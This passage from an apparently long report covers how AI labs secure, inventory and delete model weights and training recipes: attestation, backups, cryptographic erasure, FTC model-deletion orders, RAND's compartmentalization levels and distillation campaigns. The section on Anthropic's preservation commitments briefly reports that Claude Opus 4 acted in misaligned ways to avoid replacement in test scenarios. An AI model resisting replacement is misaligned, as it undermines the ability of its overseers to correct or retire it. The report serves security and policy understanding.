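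That working area was far too small to hold a model, so LeftoverLocals doesn't show that whole sets of weights leak between users. A lab should still treat a server as holding the weights until the lab has cleared the memory or switched the machine off. The log of loads and releases needs to record when the memory was cleared as well as when the serving program stopped.

### Confidential computing and attestation

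Confidential computing keeps a machine's administrators from reading the weights it is using. It requires the main processor to encrypt the protected program's memory and the accelerator to block other software from reading the accelerator's memory.

A lab also needs to know that a distant machine really is in this protected state before sending it any weights. Attestation provides the evidence, in a series of steps:

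1. The manufacturer builds a unique secret key into each device.
2. When the device starts, its hardware calculates hashes of the software it loads.
3. The lab's key server sends the device a random number. The device returns the number and the hashes, signed with its secret key. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
4. The key server checks the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.
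5. If everything matches, the key server releases the key that decrypts the weights.

Confidential computing seems to slow models only modestly. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100, Zhu, Yin and colleagues found a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical requests to a language model, and almost none for large models and long texts. Most of the delay came from moving data between the main processor and the accelerator. Answering a request moves little more than text across that link, but loading the weights moves the whole model. A lab that often restarts replicas, or updates them during reinforcement learning, might therefore see a larger slowdown.

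The key server's log is the most useful record for an inventory. Each entry shows which device received a key, what software it was running, which version of the model it could decrypt, and when. If the lab never releases keys in any other way, the log lists every machine that could have decrypted the weights. It wouldn't give an exact count of copies, because approved software might load the weights in several places, and the log doesn't show when a device removed them. It also wouldn't include copies the lab had left unencrypted elsewhere.

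The SL5 draft calls for labs to check attestation continuously and keep a log that reveals any tampering. This would provide much of the live record of running copies that the draft otherwise lacks. But Thiergart and colleagues doubt that current accelerators are ready for this role. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection and software checks depend on the main processor's protected area, so a successful attack on that processor could undermine both. The draft calls for the accelerator to control them itself.

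The manufacturers' commercial threat models also exclude physical attacks. This is a serious gap for a lab worried about insiders, because the technicians who maintain the servers have physical access to them. Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection for the chip and its memory, and they want labs to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. They warn that labs have to ask chipmakers for tamper protection while the chips are still being designed.

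An attacker might also combine individually harmless operations into a sequence that leaks data. Current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this. Thiergart and colleagues see promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that attests to the order of operations as well as the software. A lab could instead allow only larger blocks of code that it has checked as a whole, but this might make its software more complicated.

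Prime Intellect used a different check, which needs no special hardware. While generating an answer, each contributor's machine recorded a compact summary of the model's internal values every 32 tokens. A trusted machine then recalculated the values for a sample of the answers, up to 100 times faster than the contributor had generated those answers. Jaghouar and colleagues report that this reliably detects a quantized or altered model. A passing result is good evidence that the correct weights produced the answer, but it doesn't show how many other copies the contributor has. Like attestation, the check works only on machines the lab already knows about.

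## Backups, retention and proof of deletion

Copies of a model in memory disappear when the machine loses power. Stored copies are much harder to delete, because engineers design storage systems to keep data through broken disks, fires and human error, and the same protections hinder deliberate deletion. A lab that wants to remove a model from its inventory has to undo these protections one by one, and may then have to convince a regulator or a court that it has done so.

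### Why deleted files survive

Some protections are invisible to users. With replication, the storage system keeps several full copies of everything, often three, on different machines. With three copies, a 2 TB file takes up 6 TB of disk space, though users see only one file.

Erasure coding, which has nothing to do with deletion, gives similar protection in less space. The system cuts a file into *k* data pieces and calculates *m* extra pieces, so that any *k* of the *k* + *m* pieces are enough to rebuild it. The smallest example has two data pieces, *a* and *b*, and one extra piece, *a* ⊕ *b*, which has a 1 wherever the bits of *a* and *b* differ. If the disk with *b* fails, the system recovers it from the other two:

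a ⊕ (a ⊕ b) = b

With *k* = 10 and *m* = 4, a 2 TB file becomes 14 pieces of 200 GB on 14 disks, or 2.8 TB in all. To make the file unrecoverable, someone would have to destroy at least five of the disks. Even then, the nine surviving pieces could hold 90% of the weights.

Other protections keep old data. A snapshot keeps a storage volume as it was at one moment. Making one takes almost no time because the system copies nothing and just stops reusing the blocks in use at that moment. With versioning, when a user deletes or replaces a file, the system hides the old version instead of erasing it. Labs also send backups to a second site in case they lose the first. Some add a retention lock, which forbids deletion before a set date. In the strictest mode, even administrators can't lift the lock, which helps protect the data from ransomware and angry employees.

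Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model to stop refusing requests. She saves the 2 TB result on a shared file system and uploads it to the lab's object store. Two weeks later she deletes both copies. The table shows what would remain under one plausible set of rules.

| Where the data are | Effect of her delete commands | When the copy expires |
|---|---|---|
| Shared file system | The name disappears, but 14 nightly snapshots still include the file | 30 days after the last of those snapshots |
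| Main object store | The store hides the file and keeps the old version | After 90 days |
| Object store in a second region | None, because the lab doesn't pass deletions on | After a year, when the lock ends |
| Monthly tape backup | None | After seven years |

She can't see any copies, but an administrator could recover four. The 14 snapshots share the same blocks, so they hold only one copy between them. The lab would have to delete all 14 to free those blocks, which would also prevent everyone else from recovering files from those nights. Removing one file from a tape usually requires rewriting the tape.

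If the file system fails and engineers restore it from an old backup, a deleted model can also return under its original name, perhaps years after someone marked it as deleted in the inventory. The lab would have to compare every restored volume with its record of deletions.

### Keeping old models, or destroying them

Labs have good reasons to keep old weights. Engineers need the previous version if a new one turns out to be faulty, and researchers compare models across generations. Lawyers may also require labs to keep them. In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, and its lawyers issue a litigation hold that suspends routine deletion. In May 2025, a court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. A model could also be evidence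 in a dispute over its training data.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic went further and promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least the lifetime of the company. It did so partly because users become attached to particular models and researchers still have things to learn from them. Another reason is the speculative possibility that models have morally relevant preferences about being replaced. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 also engaged in misaligned behaviour to avoid replacement when it had no other option, and Anthropic hopes that preserving retired models will make such behaviour less likely.

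Anthropic calls this a small, low-cost step, and storage prices support that description. At about $23 per terabyte per month, a common list price for cloud storage, one 2 TB copy costs around $550 a year. The company still retires models because keeping them available to the public is far more expensive. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026).

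In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi passes on the objection that the promise lasts only as long as Anthropic does, and suggests that the company arrange for others to take over the weights if necessary. Otherwise, a liquidator could end up with the disks and only the inventory to show which of them hold models. "Significant internal use" is also vague. It might cover a helpful-only variant that the safety team queries every day, but probably not one made for a single evaluation.

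The main reason to destroy a model is that nobody can steal it afterwards. This applies especially to helpful-only variants, which Davidson and colleagues suggested deleting after each evaluation. Keeping a model also prolongs the lab's duties under the EU Code, which generally apply to secret weights until the lab has "securely deleted" them. A lab that promises to keep a model is therefore usually committing to guard it as well.

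A lab can largely satisfy both positions by keeping one good copy of each model (or two, for safety) and destroying the rest. But even then, a lab that releases five models a year and archives two copies of each will have 100 archived copies after ten years. It will also have moved many of them to new hardware as the old disks wore out, and each retired disk still holds a model until someone erases it. Every archived copy stays in the inventory, and its entry should also list who holds its encryption key, why the lab is keeping it and when that decision will be reviewed. Without the reason and review date, the lab may keep a model for a lawsuit that ended years ago.

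### Clearing, purging and destroying

NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, a standard American reference on erasing storage, was last revised in September 2025 (SP 800-88 Revision 2). A July draft of the revision (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) defines sanitization as making access to data infeasible "for a given level of effort", so whether a disk counts as erased depends on who might try to read it.

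Chandramouli and Hibbard describe three methods. Clearing overwrites every location that a user can address, or resets the device if it doesn't allow overwriting. This protects against simple recovery through the drive's normal interface. Purging makes recovery infeasible even with the best laboratory techniques, while leaving the drive potentially reusable. Destruction, for example by melting or burning, makes recovery just as infeasible and leaves the drive unable to store anything. Shooting a hole in a disk may leave parts of it readable. Chandramouli and Hibbard also advise against shredding or pulverising media for anything but the least sensitive data, since data are now packed so densely that even small fragments can hold useful data. A frontier lab expects attackers with government laboratories, so it should purge or destroy any disk that has held secret weights.

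Cryptographic erasure is a form of purging that leaves the data where they are and destroys the key. In a typical arrangement, the system encrypts the weights W with a data key K, then encrypts K with a second key M, called a wrapping key. It stores only the two results:

C = E_K(W), and E_M(K)

If the lab destroys M and nobody has kept K, the stored data are useless to anyone who can't break the encryption. Destroying M takes a fraction of a second whatever the size of the file, while overwriting 2 TB at 200 megabytes a second takes almost three hours.

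Cryptographic erasure is fast, but its greater advantage is that it reaches every copy encrypted under the destroyed key. If the researcher's lab had encrypted her model under a key used only for that model before storing it, destroying the key would have made all four remaining copies unreadable, including the locked one and the one on tape. The other models on the same tape, encrypted under different keys, would be unaffected. For cloud storage, Chandramouli and Hibbard note that cryptographic erasure may be the only workable way to purge data, because customers can't reach the physical disks.

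Cryptographic erasure works only if the lab encrypted the data before first storing them, because an earlier unencrypted version may still be on the drive, and if it destroys every copy of the key, including any in backups or held by a third party. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long and can be written on a sticky note as 64 characters. RAND counted the size of the weights as an advantage for the defender, but cryptographic erasure gives up that advantage because the lab must now account for copies of a key about 60 billion times smaller. Keeping the wrapping key in a hardware module that never releases it helps a good deal, but it doesn't address a data key that a program has already unwrapped and saved, or weights that someone has decrypted and stored elsewhere.

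### What researchers found on flash drives

Most servers now keep their working data on solid-state drives, which use flash memory. *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (Wei, Grupp and colleagues, 2011) tested whether erasure methods designed for magnetic disks work on these drives.

A flash-based drive writes data in small units called pages but can erase only whole blocks, which typically contain 64 to 256 pages, so it can't overwrite a page in place. When a program changes a file, the drive writes the new data to a fresh page, updates an internal map, and leaves the old page until it erases the block. The drives in the study had 6% to 25% more physical storage than their advertised capacity, which left plenty of room for old data that no ordinary program could see. Wei and colleagues created 1,000 small files on one drive and found up to 16 stale copies of some of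 them.

For each test, the researchers filled a drive or file with a recognisable pattern and applied an erasure method. They then took the drive apart and read its flash chips directly. The hardware for this cost $1,000, and they estimated that a simpler version would cost $200.

Researchers collected 12 drives, eight of which reported support for a built-in erase command. One of the eight encrypted its data, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the command had worked. Four of the other seven erased their data reliably. Two did so only if their firmware had recently been reset, but when the erase failed, they reported it. The last drive reported success but left all its data intact, and a computer could still open its file system as usual.

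In tests on solid-state drives, overwriting the whole drive twice was usually enough to erase it, but one drive still had about 1% of its data after 20 passes. Overwriting single files worked much less well. Government and commercial procedures for doing this left between about 4% and 76% of the file in their worst runs, depending on the procedure. Overwriting the free space 100 times didn't solve the problem either. A degausser, which wipes magnetic disks with a strong field, had no effect on the data in any of the seven flash chips tested, because flash doesn't store data magnetically.

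A small remnant matters less for weights than for many other secrets, because 4% of a model's weights won't run, while 4% of a list of passwords is still usable. The drive that falsely reported success is more worrying, because it would have left the complete model recoverable.

These drives are now very old, and their failure rates are not a guide to current ones. Manufacturers have since adopted a newer family of erase commands, which was still in draft in 2011 and unsupported by any of the 12 drives. To remove individual pieces of data, Liu and Aghaei Khouzani (2017) combined block erasure with encryption, which reduced overhead by 71% compared with erasure alone and by 37% compared with encryption alone. In newer official guidance, Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that overwriting may miss spare areas of flash, recommend against many-pass overwriting, and prefer erasing a whole device to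 erasing part of it. Flash still can't overwrite a page in place, so deleting one model from a server's disk remains less certain than wiping the disk.

Checking is still a weak point. Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish verification, which establishes that the erase operation finished properly, from validation, which is a judgement that the data are really gone. For most methods that leave the drive usable, verification can mean checking the tool's completion status and looking for errors. They consider sampling the drive's contents afterwards unnecessary unless the organisation requires it. The drive that reported success in 2011 might well have passed a status check. They want buyers to get assurances from manufacturers, which is probably enough for ordinary business data. A lab protecting its best model could reasonably take apart a few drives of each type to see whether the erase command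 works, or routinely destroy retired drives.

### When a regulator orders a model's deletion

Some companies have had to find and delete models because a regulator objected to the data used to build them. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts.

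Everalbum had to delete those photos, the face data of users who hadn't agreed to facial recognition, and what the order called "Affected Work Product". Washington Legal Foundation (2021), a pro-business legal group, quotes the definition, which covers models and algorithms "developed in whole or in part" using biometric information from the app's users, with no minimum share.

To comply, Everalbum had to trace its data through several stages. According to the FTC's complaint, it used scripts to extract millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with public collections to make four new training datasets. Every model trained on any of the four was affected, and so was anything developed from those models. According to the JOLT Digest, an online publication of a Harvard law journal, the company also had government customers who used its technology for identity programmes and access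 control.

The next case concerned WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, whose weight-loss app had collected data from children as young as eight without proper parental consent. Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* identifies the case as the first use of model deletion under COPPA, the US children's online privacy law. A court approved the deletion order in March 2022. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), from the law firm Wiley, quotes terms that gave the companies 90 days to destroy the affected models and confirm the destruction in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

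The companies had to give more detail about the data than about the models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) explains that, for the data, they had to describe how they had notified parents and state how many accounts they had contacted. For the models, the quoted terms require only confirmation of deletion, without a list of the models or an account of the search.

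Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, accepted a broader order in December 2023 after using facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. It had to delete the images and any models or algorithms derived from them, and tell outside companies that had received the material to do the same. The proof was again a sworn statement. In 2024, an order against the antivirus company Avast also covered products and algorithms that a subsidiary had derived from customers' browsing data.

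The FTC has not published an independent search of any of these companies' systems for leftover models. It can demand further information, and executives have a strong reason to take the statement seriously because they could be charged with perjury. But perjury requires a knowingly false statement. An executive who searches honestly, misses a backup and then swears that every model is gone has probably committed no crime, even though the backup still contains a model.

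An order of this kind would be much harder for a frontier lab to carry out. Suppose a court found that a lab had unlawfully used a set of documents, which first entered a 450,000-step pre-training run at step 200,000. If the lab had kept a milestone every 5,000 steps, as the K2-Horizon team usually did, the first 40 milestones would be clean and the last 50 affected. Every fine-tune, merge and compressed version descended from those 50 would also be affected, and arguably so would any distilled student, because its teacher had been trained on the documents. The lab could return to step 200,000 and repeat the remaining five-ninths of the run, but only if it had kept that checkpoint and a record of which data the run had used by then. Without those records, it might have to treat all 90 milestones as affected and start again.

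### What a certificate is worth

The best-known false certificates of deletion concern the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. A researcher, Aleksandr Kogan, collected data through a Facebook personality quiz and passed data to the company. About 270,000 people installed the quiz app, but it also gathered information about their friends, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people might have been affected. When the *Guardian* reported the transfer in December 2015, Facebook demanded that everyone involved delete the data and certify that they had done so. Kogan, Cambridge Analytica and a former employee, Christopher Wylie, all provided certificates.

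In March 2018, the *New York Times* reported that copies of the data still existed and that its journalists had seen some of the raw data. Cambridge Analytica maintained that it had deleted everything. Facebook said it had received reports that some of the data remained, despite the deletion certificates. Wylie said Facebook had asked him to fill in a form and had never checked. For over two years, Facebook had relied on the word of people who had reasons to keep the data and whose computers it could not search.

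In December 2019, the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, which was already bankrupt, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from them. This was over a year before the Everalbum settlement, which the Washington Legal Foundation described as apparently the first order of its kind.

A deletion certificate can be much better than a signed form. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend one that records the device's serial number, the erasure method and tool, how the erasure was verified, and the name and signature of the person who checked. A dishonest employee could still falsify the certificate, but an auditor could find and examine the device. The certificate is therefore decent evidence that one known copy is gone, though recording the location of backups is optional.

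Proving that no copy is left is a different kind of task, because it requires ruling out copies in places that nobody has listed. Chandramouli and Hibbard write that if an organisation doesn't track its media from the time they arrive, its certificates "will only show that specific media was sanitized". They also assume that the organisation knows where its sensitive information is. For a lab with a model in snapshots, caches and other companies' data centres, finding every copy is most of the problem.

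Small error rates add up quickly. If there are *n* copies and a search has a chance *q* of missing each one, independently, the chance of finding them all is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If a lab has 200 copies to find and a 1% chance of missing each, it will find them all only about 13% of the time, assuming the misses are independent. Real misses are correlated, since a search that overlooks one tape will probably overlook the whole shelf. This makes the chance of finding every copy higher than 13%, but it also means that a failed search may leave many copies behind.

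Cryptographic erasure avoids part of this problem, because destroying the key also disables any encrypted copies that the search missed.

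## Recipes: remaking a model without copying its weights

A lab that had destroyed every copy of a model, and every key, could usually train an equivalent one. It would need engineers, enough computing power and the recipe, which consists of the code, data, settings and know-how for making the model. Part of the recipe is in files, which the lab can list like any others, and the rest is in its staff's memory.

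### What a recipe contains

The training code is small. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), gives the example of a custom training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code. At 40 characters a line, 50,000 lines take up 2 megabytes, a millionth of the size of a 2 TB model. Hyperparameters are the settings that engineers choose rather than leave to training, such as the number of layers, the step size at each stage and the amount of text per step. Finding good values can take many trial runs, but they fit on a few pages.

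The training data are the largest part of a recipe. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes of text per token, that is about 62 TB, nearly 80 times the size of the model's 16-bit weights. But much of a typical training set comes from the public web, so someone with only the list of sources and the filtering program could rebuild a similar set. The filter, which selects pages worth training on, is a small file and probably a better target for a thief than the text.

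Post-training needs reward models and environments. A reward model is a network trained to score another model's answers. It has its own weights, so it belongs in the inventory twice, as weights and as part of a recipe. An environment is a collection of tasks with a program that checks each attempt, for example by running the code the model wrote.

The logs and the failed experiments are easy to undervalue. The K2-Horizon team went back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times while pre-training its largest model, and someone with the settings file but not the log would have to solve the same problems themselves. Failed experiments show which ideas not to spend money on. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this figure left out earlier research and tests, and analysts put the company's total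 hardware spending at well over $500 million. Only part of the difference went to failed experiments, since the company also used the same machines for other work.

Finally, a recipe also depends on skill that nobody has written down. For example, an engineer who has watched a test score collapse and then recover knows not to abandon the next run when it happens again. An inventory can list the repositories, data sources, reward models and logs, but it can account for unwritten skill only by listing who has worked on what.

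### Exact copies and equivalent models

An exact reproduction of a model has the same weights, bit for bit, and so the same hash. An equivalent model has different weights but can do the same things about equally well.

Exact reproduction is difficult because computers round their results. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. The answer depends on the order:

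(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

In the first line, each 100.4 rounds back down to 100. Accelerators keep more digits, but they have the same problem. A training step adds up contributions from thousands of accelerators, and the order can depend on how many machines the job has, how the software divides the tables and sometimes which chip finishes first. The resulting differences are tiny, but each step starts from the result of the last. If a relative difference of one part in ten million grew by 1% per step, it would be as large as the weights after about 1,600 steps, and K2-Horizon's largest pre-training run had 450,000 steps.

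The same thing happens in inference. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes sending one prompt 1,000 times to a Qwen model set to choose the most probable token every time. The model gave 80 different answers, which all matched for the first 102 tokens. The main cause was that servers process requests in groups, and the size of the group changes the order of the additions. The engineers rewrote the operations so that the order no longer depended on group size, and all 1,000 answers were then the same. In a separate speed test, an improved version of the rewritten operations took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

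Training is harder to make reproducible, because the order of operations has to match on every machine, possibly including different kinds of chip. *Verde*, a 2025 paper by Arun and colleagues, describes a library that enforces one order across different hardware. If two companies use it to run the same training program and report different results, a referee can find the first step where they disagree and recompute only that step. Exactly rerunning a frontier model's training would also require a record of every human decision, including each time engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and what they changed.

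Deterministic training would let an auditor rerun a short stretch of a training run and check that one recorded checkpoint leads to the next. It would also make deletion less effective. A lab that destroyed the weights but kept the recipe, the data and the random seeds would in effect still have a copy of the model, because it could use an enormous amount of computing power to recreate the same file, with the same hash. RAND's new report asks for deterministic builds of key software at its higher security levels, but that narrower requirement only means that compiling the same source code always gives the same program.

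A thief does not need a remade model to have the same hash as the original, so equivalent models are the ones that matter for security. They are also the hardest for an inventory to recognise, because nothing in the new file has to match the old one.

### Why know-how is harder to guard than weights

RAND's 2024 study covered only weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply its method to algorithmic insights, their term for the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These include training methods, post-training techniques and ways of running a finished model better, both as ideas and as the code that implements them. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and anything already public, so a recipe includes somewhat more than a collection of insights.

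Weights are large and stored on servers in known formats, at least when a lab follows good practice, while an insight can exist at once as code, a presentation slide and something an engineer could explain in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. For example, the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, is compact enough that one overheard conversation could have revealed it. Outsiders can also infer some insights from a product's behaviour, and a thief who gets the weights may learn some of the methods that produced them.

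A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they are a single model that will become outdated. A stolen training method could improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made chatbots usable. Anyone who had stolen it before publication would not have gained a model, but could have improved each one they built later.

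The report draws on a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and on follow-up interviews. Twenty experts took part, half of them remotely. As in the 2024 study, they rated how feasible each kind of attack would be. The researchers list 44 attack vectors in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the access control system
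- attacks specific to AI
- human intelligence, meaning the use of people as sources
- access to data or networks that takes real effort to obtain
- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks

Most of the 44 attack vectors come from the study of weights, and six are new. The experts worried most about human intelligence, which includes employees saying too much. They also rated several vectors as feasible even for amateurs, mainly because these depend on mistakes by the defender.

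The main remedy is compartmentalization, which means dividing what the lab knows into parts and letting few people see more than one. In the report's example, an imaginary company's training team has found a recipe that uses much less computing power than competitors need. Dr. Chen, who chooses training data on another team, wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data. The table shows what she would receive at each of the report's five levels.

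| Level | Attacker it should stop | How the company separates knowledge | What reaches Dr. Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | It doesn't | The full recipe, which any employee with a login can open |
| 2 | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | By custom: teams share with those who need to know | A summary, at the team leader's discretion |
| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Formal compartments with codewords, signed agreements and monitoring | A summary without the techniques, sent through a logged channel |
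| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys, and tags that follow copied files | A summary that two people approve, with a mark unique to her copy |
| 5 | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers | A summary on a disk, which two people hand over |

With no security, a colleague can paste the recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and nobody can work out how many copies exist. Level 4 comes closest to an inventory of recipes, because every copy of critical data carries a mark that identifies its recipient, and the operating system tags any files people make from it. If a marked document turns up at a competitor, the company can trace it to a specific transfer and date.

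Neither the mark nor the tag works on a person who reads the document and remembers it. Compartmentalization limits how much any one person could remember, which is sensible because memories can't be counted. But Dr. Chen's summary still reveals something about the recipe, and a year of such summaries might reveal a good deal. The tags also need care with AI systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with broad access could show people material from compartments they aren't cleared for.

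The security levels become much more burdensome as they rise. Levels 1 and 2 are ordinary good practice, and most frontier developers may already be close to them. Level 4 brings strict travel rules and checks on staff as they leave the building. At level 5, employees can't work on the insights from home and might have to live on site. Strict compartments also prevent researchers from combining ideas from different parts of a project, which is often how they make progress. The experts agreed that compartments were essential but disagreed about whether the higher levels were worth the damage to the work. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly wanted the advanced physical measures, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted them.

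The levels are based on the opinions of 20 people, and Dr. Chen's company is fictional, so the report is better evidence of what a lab would have to do than of how well those measures would work. It also doesn't specify which insights deserve protection. A lab would have to decide that first, which would require some sort of list.

### Two losses

In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of theft of trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice, he had taken more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023, while developing ties to technology companies in China. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one machine. They would be very useful to someone building a large training cluster, but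 they aren't a recipe for any particular model.

According to the indictment, Google noticed a later upload in December 2023 and asked Ding about it. He signed a deletion certificate stating that he had searched his devices and accounts and destroyed every copy of Google's information. He didn't mention the hundreds of files he had already taken, which Google discovered only afterwards.

The other loss was an accident. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic published a version of Claude Code, its programming tool, with a file that let anyone reconstruct the tool's roughly 512,000 lines of source code. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said that no customer data or credentials had been exposed. This was product code, which gives a Claude model its instructions and tools and runs the commands the model issues. It contained no weights or training recipe, and nobody could have trained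 a Claude model from it.

The code would still count as an algorithmic insight under RAND's definition, which includes the software "harness" around a model if it improves the results. It also shows how quickly written know-how can spread beyond any inventory. Within days, people copied the code to thousands of public repositories, and Anthropic sent takedown notices. A developer also had the program rewritten in another programming language. A search for matching files would find the copies but miss the rewritten version, which preserves much of what a competitor would want to know.

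### How fast reproduction gets cheaper

A recipe loses value as outsiders find better methods for themselves. If the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls by a factor *g* each year, a model that costs *C* today will cost

C/gᵗ

after *t* years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate for language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the computing power needed for fixed performance halved about every eight months. That is a factor of 2^(12/8), or 2.8 a year, which they round to three. It comes from better methods alone, so falling chip prices would add to it.

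Later estimates vary widely. A 2025 study of inference prices by Gundlach and colleagues also arrived at about three, while Aaron Scher argued in a December 2025 essay that the figure might be 60 for developers catching up with the frontier. The table applies several values of *g* to a model that costs $200 million, close to the figure RAND gave for Gemini Ultra. The row for ten is only an intermediate value between these estimates.

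| Yearly factor | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $67 million | $22 million | $7.4 million | $820,000 |
| 10 | $20 million | $2 million | $200,000 | $2,000 |
| 60 | $3.3 million | $56,000 | $930 | 26 cents |

Nobody will train an equivalent of Gemini Ultra for 26 cents. A factor of 60 might describe one fast year, in which followers could also learn from better models' outputs, but it can't hold for long at a fixed level of performance. Even at the rate in the lowest row, a small company could afford to train a frontier model within about five years.

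People have repeatedly reproduced GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019, in public. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, estimates that the original training run cost about $43,000, using 32 of Google's TPU chips for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. In July 2024 he trained an equivalent model for $672 on one machine with eight Nvidia H100s. By early 2026 he had reduced that to about three hours and $73. Over seven years the cost fell by a factor of nearly 600, or about 2.5 per year, through both cheaper computing and better methods.

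This is close to RAND's figure, but GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and may be a poor guide to large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, another 2025 paper, Gundlach and colleagues used small models to test many of the improvements made since 2012, which explained only a small part of the estimated gain. Most of the rest came from changes such as the switch to the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the model. If they are right, the GPT-2 figure understates how much cheaper large models have become.

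Other differences, though, suggest that the GPT-2 example understates the difficulty of remaking a frontier model. A job on eight accelerators hardly ever fails, while one on 100,000 fails many times a day, and keeping it running takes specialized skill. GPT-2 had no elaborate post-training to reproduce. The 2024 version was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages selected with the help of a much larger model, Llama 3, and the $672 doesn't include the cost of that work.

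The formula also accounts only for public knowledge. If a lab's private methods are two years ahead and *g* is three, a thief who gets them can train the same model for a ninth of what it would cost with public methods, saving about $178 million on a $200 million run. If the lead is worth only a factor of two, outsiders will catch up in about eight months. A list of recipes should therefore include a review date for each entry, because some will by then no longer be secrets worth guarding.

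### Distillation as a partial recipe

Outsiders can get part of what a recipe would give them by distilling the finished model through its API, though they normally have only its text to work with. For a question *x* and an answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the student's training lowers

L = −Σ log p_S(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p_S is the probability the student gives to each token the teacher actually wrote. If the teacher was 70% sure of one word and 25% sure of another, the customer sees only the one that came out. It takes many questions to make up for this.

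Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said early in 2026 that Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, were distilling their models on a large scale. In September, Anthropic counted almost 200 million uses of Claude that it linked to suspected distillation, according to cash.ch's *US-Embargo wirft China bei KI-Entwicklung offenbar zurück*. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

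On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA published a joint advisory on Chinese firms extracting capabilities from American models. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), it accused six firms (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies also said that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure left out the true cost of data obtained this way. They linked particular models to particular sources, saying for example that Moonshot had used "significant" data from Anthropic's Fable to train Kimi K3, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

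Moonshot initially declined to comment, The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* reported. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose story appears in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Moonshot has told Chinese media that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation, VOA reports. An unnamed insider contradicts this in the story that cash.ch carries, and says that Moonshot has turned to Google's and Meta's models as Claude and ChatGPT became harder to reach.

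China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless, described distillation as a neutral technique used everywhere, and said American developers had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The ministry is right that the practice isn't only Chinese. Engadget notes that Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output. His admission doesn't settle whether the six firms broke the American companies' terms of use, which is a large part of the agencies' complaint.

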